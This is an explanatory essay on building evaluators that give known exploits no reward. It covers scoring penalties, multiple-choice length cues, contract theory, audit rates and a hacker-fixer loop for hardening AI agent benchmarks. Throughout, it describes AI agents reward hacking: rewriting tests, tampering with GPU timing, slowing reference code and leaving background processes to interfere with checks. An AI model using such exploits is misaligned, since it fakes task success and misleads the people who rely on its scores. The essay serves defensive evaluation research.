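# Designing evaluators that pay a known exploit nothing, and what this guarantees against other exploits

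## What it means for an exploit to earn nothing

An evaluator is anything that scores a piece of work. It can be a suite of automatic tests, a rubric (a weighted list of what an answer should contain and which errors it should avoid), a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human judgments), a second AI model acting as judge, or a panel of people. AI developers use evaluators to compare finished systems and to train new ones. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, the evaluator scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This can include behaviour the designers never meant to reward.

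The system under evaluation is called a policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a rule that takes everything the system has done and observed so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The true reward is what the designer wants from the policy, and the proxy reward is the score the evaluator gives in its place. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true reward, or harms it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Useful proxies that rule out every such change exist only over a restricted set of policies. An exploit is a strategy that scores well on the evaluator without doing the task.

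Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings. The admissions rule is the policy, rejecting the best applicants is the exploit, the rating is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality that readers think the rating measures.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe an example from AI training. The KernelBench benchmark tests whether AI systems can write GPU programs that are both correct and fast. Its evaluator compares a program's output with a reference answer and times the run. Some submissions interfere with the timing, so the evaluator records an enormous speedup for unoptimized code. In five other collections of command-line tasks for AI agents, Zhong and colleagues found that leading models could pass 323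 of 1,968 tasks (16%) by cheating, without seeing the evaluator's code.

### Three meanings of zero

When a designer changes an evaluator so that a known exploit earns nothing, "nothing" can mean a raw score of zero, no advantage over an honest answer, or no net gain after subtracting the exploit's costs. The kind of evaluator mostly determines which of these a study reports.

A raw score of zero is the natural target when the evaluator only passes or fails the work. The usual measure is then the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that earn the target reward without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues report it, as do Zeng, Zhong and colleagues in their October 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Whether an attempt did the task has to be judged separately, because a model told to cheat sometimes just solves the problem. When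 Zhong and colleagues collected 4,848 passing attempts from models told to cheat, a judge model classed only 75% of them as hacks. The rate is also an average, so at 10%, one attack in ten still earns full marks, and training would reinforce that attack.

Rubrics rarely give a useless answer exactly zero, since even a useless answer can name the expected topics. Studies of rubrics therefore tend to compare. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have a model read a rubric and write an answer that collects as many of its points as it can and is of as little use as it can manage. A copy of the model that has not seen the rubric answers the task honestly, and a judge scores both. The exploit lead is the difference:

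exploit lead = score of the exploit − score of the honest answer

They accept a rubric unrepaired only if the honest answer beats the exploit by at least 0.20, on a scale where 1 means full marks. The exploit's lead must therefore be −0.20 or lower, which is stricter than requiring no lead. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how large the lead can get. Its tasks supply too little evidence for a definite answer, so an honest response has to admit this. In one recorded draw, an answer that asserted a preventive probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than the honest baseline. A single draw cannot show how often this happens.

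The lead matters because some training methods respond only to it. Dai and colleagues train with group-relative policy optimization, in which the system writes several answers to the same task and the algorithm strengthens or weakens each one according to its score minus the group's average. If three honest answers score 0.8 and an exploit scores 0.6, the average is 0.75, so training makes the exploit rarer even though its raw score is fairly high. If the three honest answers score 0 and the exploit scores 0.1, the average is 0.025, so training strengthens the exploit. An evaluator that gives an exploit a raw score near zero can therefore still reinforce it if honest answers score even lower.

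Under the remaining meaning, no net gain, the exploit is still possible but carries a penalty. HealthBench Professional, the set of 525 physician-written medical tasks on which Dai and colleagues test their systems, subtracts 0.0147 from the score for every additional 500 characters. Padding an answer with 1,000 characters of filler therefore raises the adjusted score only if the filler raises the rubric score by more than 0.0294.

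Bluffing has a similar remedy. Most AI benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, so a system that does not know loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and zero for "I don't know", with the threshold t written into the instructions. A system whose answer is right with probability p can then expect

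p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applied a rule of this form to products that look up documents before they answer. A wrong answer cost four points there, so answering paid only at a confidence above 80%. A lucky bluff still collects its full point under such a rule, and only the average changes. Profit also depends on who is playing: an exploit that costs one system more effort than it returns may be cheap for a more capable one.

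An evaluator that rejects everything satisfies all three measures, because it gives every exploit zero reward, no lead and no profit. Any claim that an exploit earns nothing therefore needs to be accompanied by the honest pass rate, which is the share of legitimate solutions that the evaluator still accepts. Zhong and colleagues write that a defense is useless if it also rejects valid solutions.

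Measuring success on honest attempts as well as on exploits can change which repair looks better. Zeng and colleagues repaired the same 102 evaluators in two ways, once checking that legitimate solutions still passed and once without that check. When Claude Opus 5 attacked the evaluators without hints, the unchecked repair looked better, with 18.6% of attempts succeeding against 24.5% for the checked repair. But the model's success rate on honest attempts, which was 93.1% before any repair, was 83.0% after the unchecked repair and 93.8% after the checked one.

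That baseline is necessary because an honest solve rate depends on both the evaluator's strictness and the solver's ability, so a drop after a repair is better evidence that the repair blocks honest work than a low rate alone. The rate also depends on which honest solutions are tested. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by checking each repair against a single reference solution, and they missed that one repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that the reference never used. Dai's margin of 0.20 partly guards against overly strict evaluators, since an evaluator that scores everything zero produces a lead of zero and fails the test. However, it protects only one honest answer per task, and a different honest answer may still score badly.

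### The multiple-choice test

Examiners met all of this long before AI researchers did. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a candidate who knows nothing and guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time. The classic remedy deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer: the score is the number right minus the number wrong divided by n − 1, where n is the number of options. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the formula to Holzinger in 1924 and count it among 21 scoring methods in 258 sources. With four options a wrong answer costs a third of a point, and blind guessing earns on average

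1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.

This is a zero of the no-profit kind. It is also the rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with t set to 1/4, the probability that a random guess is correct.

A candidate who also knows nothing but always picks the longest option, and is right 40% of the time, earns 0.40 − 0.60/3 = 0.20 points per question, or 20 points on a 100-question test. The designer tuned the evaluator against blind guessing, a listed strategy, but the penalty does not stop an unlisted strategy like picking the longest option from earning points. In general, a strategy that is right with probability q earns (4q − 1)/3 points per question, which is positive whenever q exceeds one quarter. The score is the same whether the correct answers come from knowing medicine or from knowing how people write exams. Kanzow and colleagues state in their calculations that they assume the options contain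 no cues.

Real multiple-choice questions often give away the answer by making the correct option the longest. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists this as a common mistake among both novice and experienced question writers, who add detail to the correct answer to make it indisputable. Spain selects its specialist doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists through four-option tests that give three points for a right answer and take one for a wrong one, which is the classic correction for guessing multiplied by three. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) examined the 839 valid questions from January 2026. Always choosing the longest option was right for 290 of them, or about 35%. A statistical classifier using eleven surface features, such as length, position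 and absolute words, did no better. AI benchmarks can give away more. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions until the developers fixed the problem.

| Strategy and test | Right answers | Points per question at +1 and −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing, any four-option test | 25% | 0 |
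| Longest option, all four Spanish exams | 34.6% | 0.13 |
| Longest option, Spanish medical exam only | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Longest option, geoscience benchmark after repair | 43.2% | 0.24 |
| Longest option, geoscience benchmark before repair | over 55% | over 0.40 |

On the medical exam's own scale, someone who always picks the longest option earns about 117 of 609 possible points without reading a single question. With four options, this strategy breaks even at 25% accuracy, not 50%. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* reports 43.2% accuracy for the strategy, which is well above break-even, but treats its length problem as largely dealt with because the strategy fails more often than it succeeds.

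An examiner who learns of the longest-option strategy can add it to the list and raise the penalty. At two thirds of a point per wrong answer, a candidate who is right 40% of the time earns 0.40 − 0.60 × 2/3 = 0. But the higher penalty also hurts honest candidates with partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out one of the four options and guesses among the other three gained an average of 1/9 of a point under the old penalty and loses 1/9 under the new one, so they now do better to leave the question blank. A cue that is right 45% of the time still earns points on average. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation study from October 2026, also notes that there is limited evidence that guessing penalties improve pass-or-fail decisions, and that they may measure a candidate's willingness to take risks.

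The alternative is to leave the scoring alone and rewrite the options. Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues (2016), in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, followed the Spanish medical exam from 2009 to 2013, when it had five options and a penalty of a quarter point, so that blind guessing already earned zero. The share of questions with flaws that help test-wise candidates fell from 30% to 20%, and overlong correct answers became significantly rarer. Implausible wrong options did not, and stayed at 10 to 15% of questions. (The 39.4% from 2026 does not show that the length flaw came back, since counting flawed questions and measuring a strategy's hit rate are different exercises, and the exam has changed format.)

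Repairs to AI benchmarks have had similar results. The geoscience developers lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the length cue but did not remove it. They had also noticed that "always" appeared only in wrong options, but after the repair, synonyms of "always" still gave wrong options away. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and looked at earlier attempts to fix such tests. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular general-knowledge benchmark, used a language model to write extra wrong options. Accuracy dropped, as its makers intended, but some of the new options were implausible and some questions now had more than one correct answer. Implausible options give test-wise test-takers a new cue, and when a question has a second correct answer, the key can mark honest test-takers wrong for choosing it.

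Distinguishing an exploit from honest work takes some care. A model that answers a multiple-choice question from the options alone may have picked the odd one out, or it may have inferred the question and answered it. Balepur and colleagues count only picking the odd one out as a shortcut. They ask the model to reconstruct the question, and flag the item if the model picked the right option but reconstructed the wrong question.

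### From fixed scores to opponents

Examiners find cues by reading their own questions and consulting lists of known flaws. AI researchers have proposed having an adversary do the search. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, observed that a learning system is in effect the adversary of its reward function, and that the system can be powerful and inventive while the reward function is static and cannot respond. The agenda suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the system rates as high reward but a human would label as low. This checking agent would有 to be in some sense more powerful than the system it checks. Ten years later, Zeng and colleagues are testing how far that condition can be relaxed, by giving a weaker model more computing time and letting it read the evaluator's code.

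Leike and colleagues applied this idea to learned reward models. They reprinted a graph from an experiment on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model rose while the actual game score collapsed. One of the remedies Leike and colleagues suggested was to train agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, much as organisations employ red teams to attack their own defenses. A person would review each failure the agents found and add it to the training data. Leike and colleagues worried that this might require more human feedback than people could provide. In the 2026 system of Dai and colleagues, language models attack, judge and repair, which removes the need for that feedback but replaces the human reviewer with a model that can misjudge.

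In 2023 Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed judging a whole oversight process, including any humans and AI assistants in it, by how well a model trained to misbehave can score under it. If the model's best efforts still score poorly, that is evidence that the process is adequate for that model in that setting. The exploit's score becomes a property of the evaluator that a designer can report and try to lower.

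Lowering the reward for an exploit raises two questions. Can a designer reduce a known exploit's reward to nothing without penalizing honest work too much? And if so, what does that guarantee about exploits the designer has not identified?

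## When a reward can be built that pays a listed strategy nothing

Suppose a designer knows a few exploits and how often each one produces each result the evaluator can observe. The designer can then determine exactly whether some scoring rule gives all these exploits nothing while still rewarding honest work, by checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

Let the evaluator sort every attempt into one of a fixed number of outcomes and attach a reward to each outcome. If a strategy produces the outcomes with fixed frequencies, its average score is each frequency multiplied by the reward for that outcome, all added up. Write h for the frequencies of honest work, e₁, e₂ and so on for those of the listed exploits, r for the rewards, and a dot for multiplying and adding. The designer wants rewards such that

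eᵢ · r ≤ 0 for every listed exploit i, and h · r > 0.

By Farkas' lemma, such rewards exist exactly when the outcome frequencies of honest work are not a mixture of the exploits' frequencies. They are a mixture if someone could produce each outcome as often as honest work does by picking among the exploits at random with suitable probabilities.

If no exploit scores above zero on average, a random choice among them cannot either, so honest work that produces the same outcomes as that random choice cannot score above zero. To show the converse, we can represent each strategy as a point whose coordinates are its outcome frequencies. The mixtures of two exploits fill the line segment between their points, and the mixtures of three fill a triangle. If the point for honest work lies outside the region of mixtures, a flat surface fits between the two, and the direction perpendicular to it, pointing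 toward honest work, gives the reward for each outcome. Because frequencies add up to one, adding a constant to every reward shifts all scores equally, so the designer can set the score at the surface to zero.

The simplest mixture is a single exploit that produces each outcome exactly as often as honest work does. No reward based on the existing outcomes can separate the two, so the designer has to observe something new.

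### A coding task with three outcomes

For example, an AI agent might have to repair a faulty program. The evaluator distinguishes three outcomes: the tests pass after the agent changed the source code, the tests pass after the agent changed the tests, or the tests fail. Honest work produces these outcomes with frequencies (0.8, 0, 0.2). Exploit A, which mostly rewrites the tests, produces them with frequencies (0.1, 0.9, 0). If the rewards are (1, −1/9, 0), exploit A averages 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and honest work averages 0.8.

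A penalty of 1/9 is only just enough. If A reached the first outcome 20% of the time instead of 10%, it would earn about 0.11. A penalty of a full point would be safer, and it wouldn't lower the reward for honest work, because honest work never changes the tests in this example.

Exploit B, which is not on the list, changes the source code so that the visible tests pass even though the job isn't done. Its frequencies are (0.9, 0, 0.1). Under the same rewards it earns 0.9, more than honest work earns.

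The designer can add B to the list. Honest work is still not a mixture of the listed exploits, since any mixture that includes A contains changed tests, and B alone passes too often. Suitable rewards therefore exist, and (−1, 1/9, 9) is one example. With these rewards, both exploits earn zero and honest work earns 1.0, but an agent that fails on purpose earns 9.

| Strategy | Passes, source changed | Passes, tests changed | Fails | Score with (1, −1/9, 0) | Score with (−1, 1/9, 9) |
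|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Exploit A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Deliberate failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Other reward values would not have helped. Let x be the reward for passing with changed source code and y the reward for failing. Exploit B earns at most zero if 0.9x + 0.1y ≤ 0, and honest work earns something if 0.8x + 0.2y > 0. Together these imply y > x, so failing must earn a higher reward than passing. If the designer also lists deliberate failure as an exploit, the problem has no solution, because an agent that uses B eight times out of nine and fails on purpose the ninth time produces (0.8, 0, 0.2), exactly what honest work produces.

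A held-out test, which the agent cannot see while it works, provides the missing observation by splitting the first outcome in two. Suppose that when the visible tests pass, honest work also passes the held-out test 95% of the time and B does so 10% of the time, and that A passes it whenever A has left the tests alone. The outcomes are now "passes everything", "passes only the visible tests", "passes, tests changed" and "fails". Their probabilities, in that order, are (0.76, 0.04, 0, 0.2) for honest work, (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0) for A and (0.09, 0.81, 0, 0.1) for B. Rewards of (1, −1/9, −1/9, 0) average zero for A, B and deliberate failure, and still average about 0.76 for honest work.

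In principle a much weaker held-out test would do. Let s be the probability that an honest pass survives the held-out test, and t the probability that one of B's passes does. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for not surviving, the same penalty that takes the profit out of bluffing, brings B to zero and leaves honest work with

0.8 × (s − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive whenever s is greater than t. The cost rises steeply as the two get closer, however. With s at 0.95 and t at 0.90, the penalty is 9 points, which honest work incurs on 4% of attempts, and its average falls to 0.4. With t at 0.94 the penalty is nearly 16 points and honest work averages 0.13. At that point, underestimating t by a single percentage point would be enough to put B ahead of honest work again.

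Researchers who count exploits in coding agents also need evidence beyond a passing score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats a pass on a leaky evaluator as ambiguous, since the submission may have solved the task or manipulated the score. The study therefore runs each submission through a stricter evaluator and searches its code for known tricks. Neither check is enough alone, because the stricter evaluator may reject a submission for unrelated reasons, and suspicious code may never run. The study counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if it passes the leaky evaluator, fails the stricter one and contains a known trick.

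Sometimes the existing records contain too little information for such a comparison. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded agent runs, but the evaluators' own records almost never showed whether an attempted exploit had affected the reward. The agents also did legitimate work before exploiting anything, so neither a scan of the starting conditions nor a check of the final answer would have caught them. The missing information had to come from monitoring the runs themselves.

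### The same condition in contract theory

Economists arrived at this condition while studying how to pay someone whose effort they cannot see. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe the standard model, in which a principal observes only outcomes and promises a payment for each. An agent then picks the action with the highest expected payment minus its cost. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that payments can induce a given action exactly when no mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome frequencies at a lower cost. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) gives an example with four actions, where an even mixture of two of them produces the same outcome frequencies as the most desirable action at a lower cost, so no ordinary contract can induce that action.

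A designer can also use the cost term. If an exploit looks exactly like honest work, no reward can favour the honest version, but honest work is still the better strategy for the policy if the exploit takes more effort. This holds only if training penalises effort, for example through length or computing time. A policy trained on the score alone has no reason to prefer the strategy that takes less effort.

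Contract theory also explains why the reward schemes that defeated exploit B rewarded failure. With only two possible actions, the contract with the lowest expected payment pays for a single outcome, the one with the highest ratio of frequency under the desired action to frequency under the alternative. For honest work against B, that ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.9, for passing and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for failing, so failure is the best available evidence of honesty. With the held-out test, the ratio for passing everything is 0.76/0.09, which is more than 8, so it makes sense to reward success again.

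Dütting and colleagues note that optimal contracts may pay less for a better outcome and that small errors in the assumed frequencies can upset them. A designer can require that payments never fall as outcomes improve, but can then induce fewer actions. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), the condition for inducing an action is then that no mixture of other actions takes less effort and does at least as well across the whole range of outcomes. If an evaluator only passes or fails work, the policy ignores effort, and an exploit passes at least as often as honest work, then no reward that pays at least as much for a pass as for a failure can put honest work ahead.

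When more results are recorded, a mixture of other strategies is less likely to match a strategy's result frequencies exactly. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) finds that such a match almost never occurs when actions affect many results independently of one another. Suppose honest work passes each of two checks half the time, independently, while one exploit always passes both and another strategy always fails both. Flipping a coin between these two gives the same pass rate on each check as honest work, but the checks always agree, whereas for honest work they disagree half the time. A rubric that adds up points for each check gives the coin flip and honest work the same average score. A reward based on the combination of results can distinguish them, but only by giving the highest reward for passing exactly one check, which few designers would want.

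One result in this literature does cover actions the principal has never thought of. Carroll (2015), as summarized by Dütting and colleagues, assumed that the principal knows some of the agent's actions and that others may exist. The best worst-case guarantee then comes from paying the agent a fixed fraction α of the value produced. Suppose a known action produces value R₀ at cost c₀. The agent will switch to an unknown action with value R and cost c only if αR − c is at least αR₀ − c₀. Since c cannot be negative, R must be at least R₀ − c₀/α. For example, if α is one half, R₀ is 10 and c₀ is 1, the agent will not switch to any action that produces less than 8. But the principal must measure the true value to pay a share of it, and designers use proxies because they usually cannot measure it.

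### Proxies that never reverse a preference

The linear argument covers only comparisons between honest work and the listed exploits. Skalse and colleagues studied a much stricter standard. They call a proxy unhackable if it never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, meets this standard but is useless. An equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, also meets it, but building one requires knowing the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy is unhackable.

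Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives no points for the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never gives a higher score to a plan that cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

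The general theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, the same linear form as before.

For a finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line, every true reward has an intermediate proxy, meaning one that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. A preference must pass through a tie before it reverses, so the designer can stop at the first tie. At that point the reward has lost a distinction between policies but has not reversed any preference.

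The condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line is a correction from May 2026. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this is not enough. Along a single line, every reward rises in one direction, rises in the other or stays flat. A proxy therefore agrees with the true reward everywhere, reverses it everywhere or is trivial, and if it ties two policies with different visit counts, it ties all of them. Any set of only two policies has this problem. The paper describes the omission as minor, and the condition is easy to satisfy in practice.

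The other theorem is discouraging. If the set of policies contains an open set, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. Suppose the cleaning robot may now choose rooms at random, and compare cleaning only the attic with cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic half the time. The owner prefers the second plan, by 1.5 points to 1. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives the first plan 1 point and the second 0.5, so it is now hackable, although it was unhackable when the robot had to make fixed choices.

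*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains the general case by comparing the directions in which a small change to a policy raises the proxy and the true reward fastest. Unless those directions coincide at every policy, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Restricting the policies to those that already score well, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because both sets still contain open sets. This theorem fits language models better than the finite one does, because training adjusts their next-word probabilities in small steps.

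This result rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not mean that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training would be unlikely to find, such as their example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A reward can therefore give every listed exploit no reward, be useful in training and still be hackable under this definition.

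### The designer moves first

Whether a hackable reward does harm depends on what the policy does with it. The designer fixes the evaluator, and training then searches for a best response, the strategy that earns the most reward from it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader and the policy as follower. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes reward hacking as the follower responding as it should to a misspecified commitment, here an evaluator that doesn't reward what the designer intended.

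A leader should choose the reward that will produce the behaviour it wants, even if another reward describes its preferences more accurately. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, illustrate this with a language model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a moderate penalty, using the user's values as rewards raises the frequency of the neutral answer only to 23%. Rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raise it to 69%, and the average value to the user is then 1.69 instead of 1.23.

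The slanted answer receives no reward under the second set of rewards, but the model still gives it 31% of the time. Giving a strategy no reward does not eliminate it when training also keeps the policy close to the original model. More extreme rewards would reduce that share further, but Wang and colleagues cap rewards because large departures from the original model can also lead to reward hacking.

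Leaders can also commit to acting at random. In a small game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once, but 3.5 by committing to a coin flip that the follower knows about. The useful application for evaluators is auditing at random.

### How often to audit

The held-out test in the coding example ran on every attempt. If the extra observation is expensive, such as a review by an expert, the designer can commit to making it on a random share p of attempts. Let g be what an undetected exploit gains over honest work, and F what a detected one loses. Cheating then gains

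(1 − p) × g − p × F

on average, which is zero when p = g/(g + F). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, auditing 20% of attempts is enough. The formula is a special case of one that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives for inspectors in areas such as arms control and tax auditing. At exactly 20% the cheat is indifferent, so a careful inspector goes slightly higher. At 21%, cheating loses 0.05 per attempt.

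Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this audit rate in advance and the other side can verify it, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. If the two sides instead choose at the same time, the inspector audits at the same rate, but the other side still cheats some of the time.

The calculation needs several assumptions, the first being that the evaluator can impose the penalty F. Many evaluators can't score an attempt below zero, so F is zero and the designer has to audit every attempt to leave an exploit with no expected gain. Removing only the exploit's lead over honest work takes fewer audits. Suppose honest work passes 80% of the time, an unaudited exploit always passes and an audited one scores zero. If a fraction p of attempts is audited, the exploit averages 1 − p, so auditing 20% of attempts removes its lead. On hard tasks where honest work passes only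 10% of the time, the required rate is 90%.

The gain must also be no larger than the designer assumed. At an audit rate of 20%, an exploit that gains 2 instead of 1 still yields an average of 0.8 per attempt, and the audit rate must rise to one third to deter it. The policy must also respond to the average reward, because at the 20% rate four out of five exploits go unpunished and keep their full gain.

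Audits also have to be unpredictable. A policy that can recognize an audited task will cheat on the others, and a policy that can count audits will wait until they run out. In von Stengel's model with two periods, exactly one inspection and the same penalty of 4, the inspector's best plan is to inspect the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise the second. The other side still expects to gain 1/6, because it can cheat freely in the second period if the inspection was used in the first. Auditing each period independently with probability 20% would leave no expected gain, although it uses only 0.4 inspections on average.

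False alarms also raise the audit rate needed to keep cheating from being the better choice. If audits wrongly penalize 5% of the honest attempts they check, honest work loses an average of 0.04 per attempt at an audit rate of 20%, while cheating averages zero. The audit rate has to rise to about 21% to make the two equal again.

Finally, the formula assumes that an audit always detects the exploit. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) instead assumes that an inspection catches a violator with probability λ, which raises the required audit rate to g/(λ(g + F)). In the example, an auditor who detects the exploit in half of the audits where it is present has to audit 40% of attempts. With a detection rate below 20%, cheating stays profitable even if every attempt is audited. For an exploit that the auditor does not recognize at all, λ is zero and no audit rate is high enough.

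## Repairing program checks by repeated attack

A designer can set the reward for an exploit, or audit for it, only after someone has found it. When the evaluator is a program, language models can search for exploits. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a procedure they call the hacker-fixer loop, in which one AI agent attacks an evaluator, another repairs it, and a third checks that honest work still passes. The process then repeats on the repaired version.

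### How the loop works

Before the loop starts, a solver (a model told to do the task honestly) gets up to four tries at the original task. Tasks it can't solve are dropped, because its failure after a repair wouldn't show whether the repair had made them impossible.

At the start of each round, the hacker receives the task and an instruction to earn full reward without doing the work. It has up to three attempts and can read summaries of the failed ones before trying again. If an attempt succeeds, the fixer studies its record. If the fixer decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the evaluator alone. Otherwise, it edits a copy of the evaluator to block the exploit, and the solver attempts the task once against the edited copy. If the solver passes, the edit becomes permanent. If the solver fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again with the record of that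 failure.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds of attack and repair. It ends early if all three of the hacker's attempts in a round fail. The loop then labels the task robust, which means only that one model failed three times in a row. It also ends early if the fixer classes the hacker's work as legitimate in three consecutive rounds.

Repeated attacks are necessary because tasks often have several independent weaknesses. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed without doing so by faking the software package, the running process, or the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking any one of these exploits leaves the other two open.

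Zhong and colleagues also let the hacker read the evaluator's code, although the attackers they want to stop will not see it. KernelBench, the benchmark for GPU programs, computes a speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. A hacker with access to the code slowed the reference down instead of speeding up its own program, and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862. Hackers with access succeeded with this exploit twice, while hackers without access never found it in 49 attempts. The loop withdraws access after eight rounds of attack and repair, so that any final "robust" label is based on attacks under the conditions a real attacker would face.

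The loops that run on different tasks share a pool of fixes. When a fixer repairs something that many tasks have in common, such as the timing code, it publishes the repair to the pool, and fixers on other tasks can adopt it. Each loop must still run its own attack after every round spent importing fixes, so it cannot rely on the pool alone. These importing rounds do not count toward the limit of ten, so a run can last longer, as the KernelBench run did with 14 rounds.

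### One shared evaluator and 77 different ones

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, as both hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired evaluators with stronger models that had not been used in the loop. For KernelBench, they collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try each one about nine times, which produced 133 attacks. Of these, 62% succeeded against the original evaluator, and none succeeded against the evaluators from the eighth round onward. When the models attacked without any hints, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

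The attackers wrote all these submissions once, and the researchers rescored them with each version of the evaluator. This is a fair shortcut for an attacker that submits once and never learns the result. It does not cover an adaptive attacker, which searches again after the evaluator changes, or a policy in training, which gets a score for every attempt.

On Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, the same loop achieved much less. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks based on eight documented exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. On 92% of the tasks, at least one of the eight exploits still worked.

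KernelBench and Terminal Bench differ mainly in how much their tasks share. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use one evaluator, so a repair by any fixer protects every task. The pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks, and the final evaluator for the first task, matrix multiplication, contained changes from 13 other tasks and none from its own. On Terminal Bench, each task has its own tests, so the pool can only share fixes to the common setup around them.

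The documented exploits for Terminal Bench were also harder to block. All eight tamper with software that the tests depend on. The agent works in the same container as the tests, by default with the same permissions, so protecting one program leaves others exposed. The most successful exploit leaves a process running in the background to interfere once testing begins. It worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after.

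Some repairs made these exploits succeed more often. In a version of the loop where the hacker could not read the evaluator's code, the success rate of documented exploits rose from 52% to 56%. When the researchers counted only attempts that a judge model confirmed as hacks, the rate rose from 43% to 51%. According to the researchers, this hacker never tried exploits of the documented kind, so the fixer did not defend against them, and its other repairs added scripts that such exploits could hijack.

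A few tasks cannot be repaired in their present form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the designer would have to rebuild the environment to let the evaluator observe the disk itself.

### When the honest check is too weak

The final evaluator that produced the 0% on KernelBench also rejected every honest solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had written. One repair had blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, which the task instructions use in their model solution. The repair was accepted because Zhong and colleagues checked repairs on this benchmark against a single reference solution.

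In round 11 a fixer wrote an honest solution, saw it fail and narrowed the repair. The honest pass rate rose to 94% for Gemini but only to 22% for Opus, because another repair broke a way of calling the GPU's mathematics library that Opus often uses. The pool can spread mistakes as easily as improvements, and in the next two rounds the fixer imported the broad version of the repair from it again.

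After the loop finished, the researchers showed a fixer one of the rejected honest solutions and asked for the smallest change to the check that would let it pass. This raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, while the pass rate for exploits stayed at 0%. The headline result is for this relaxed version.

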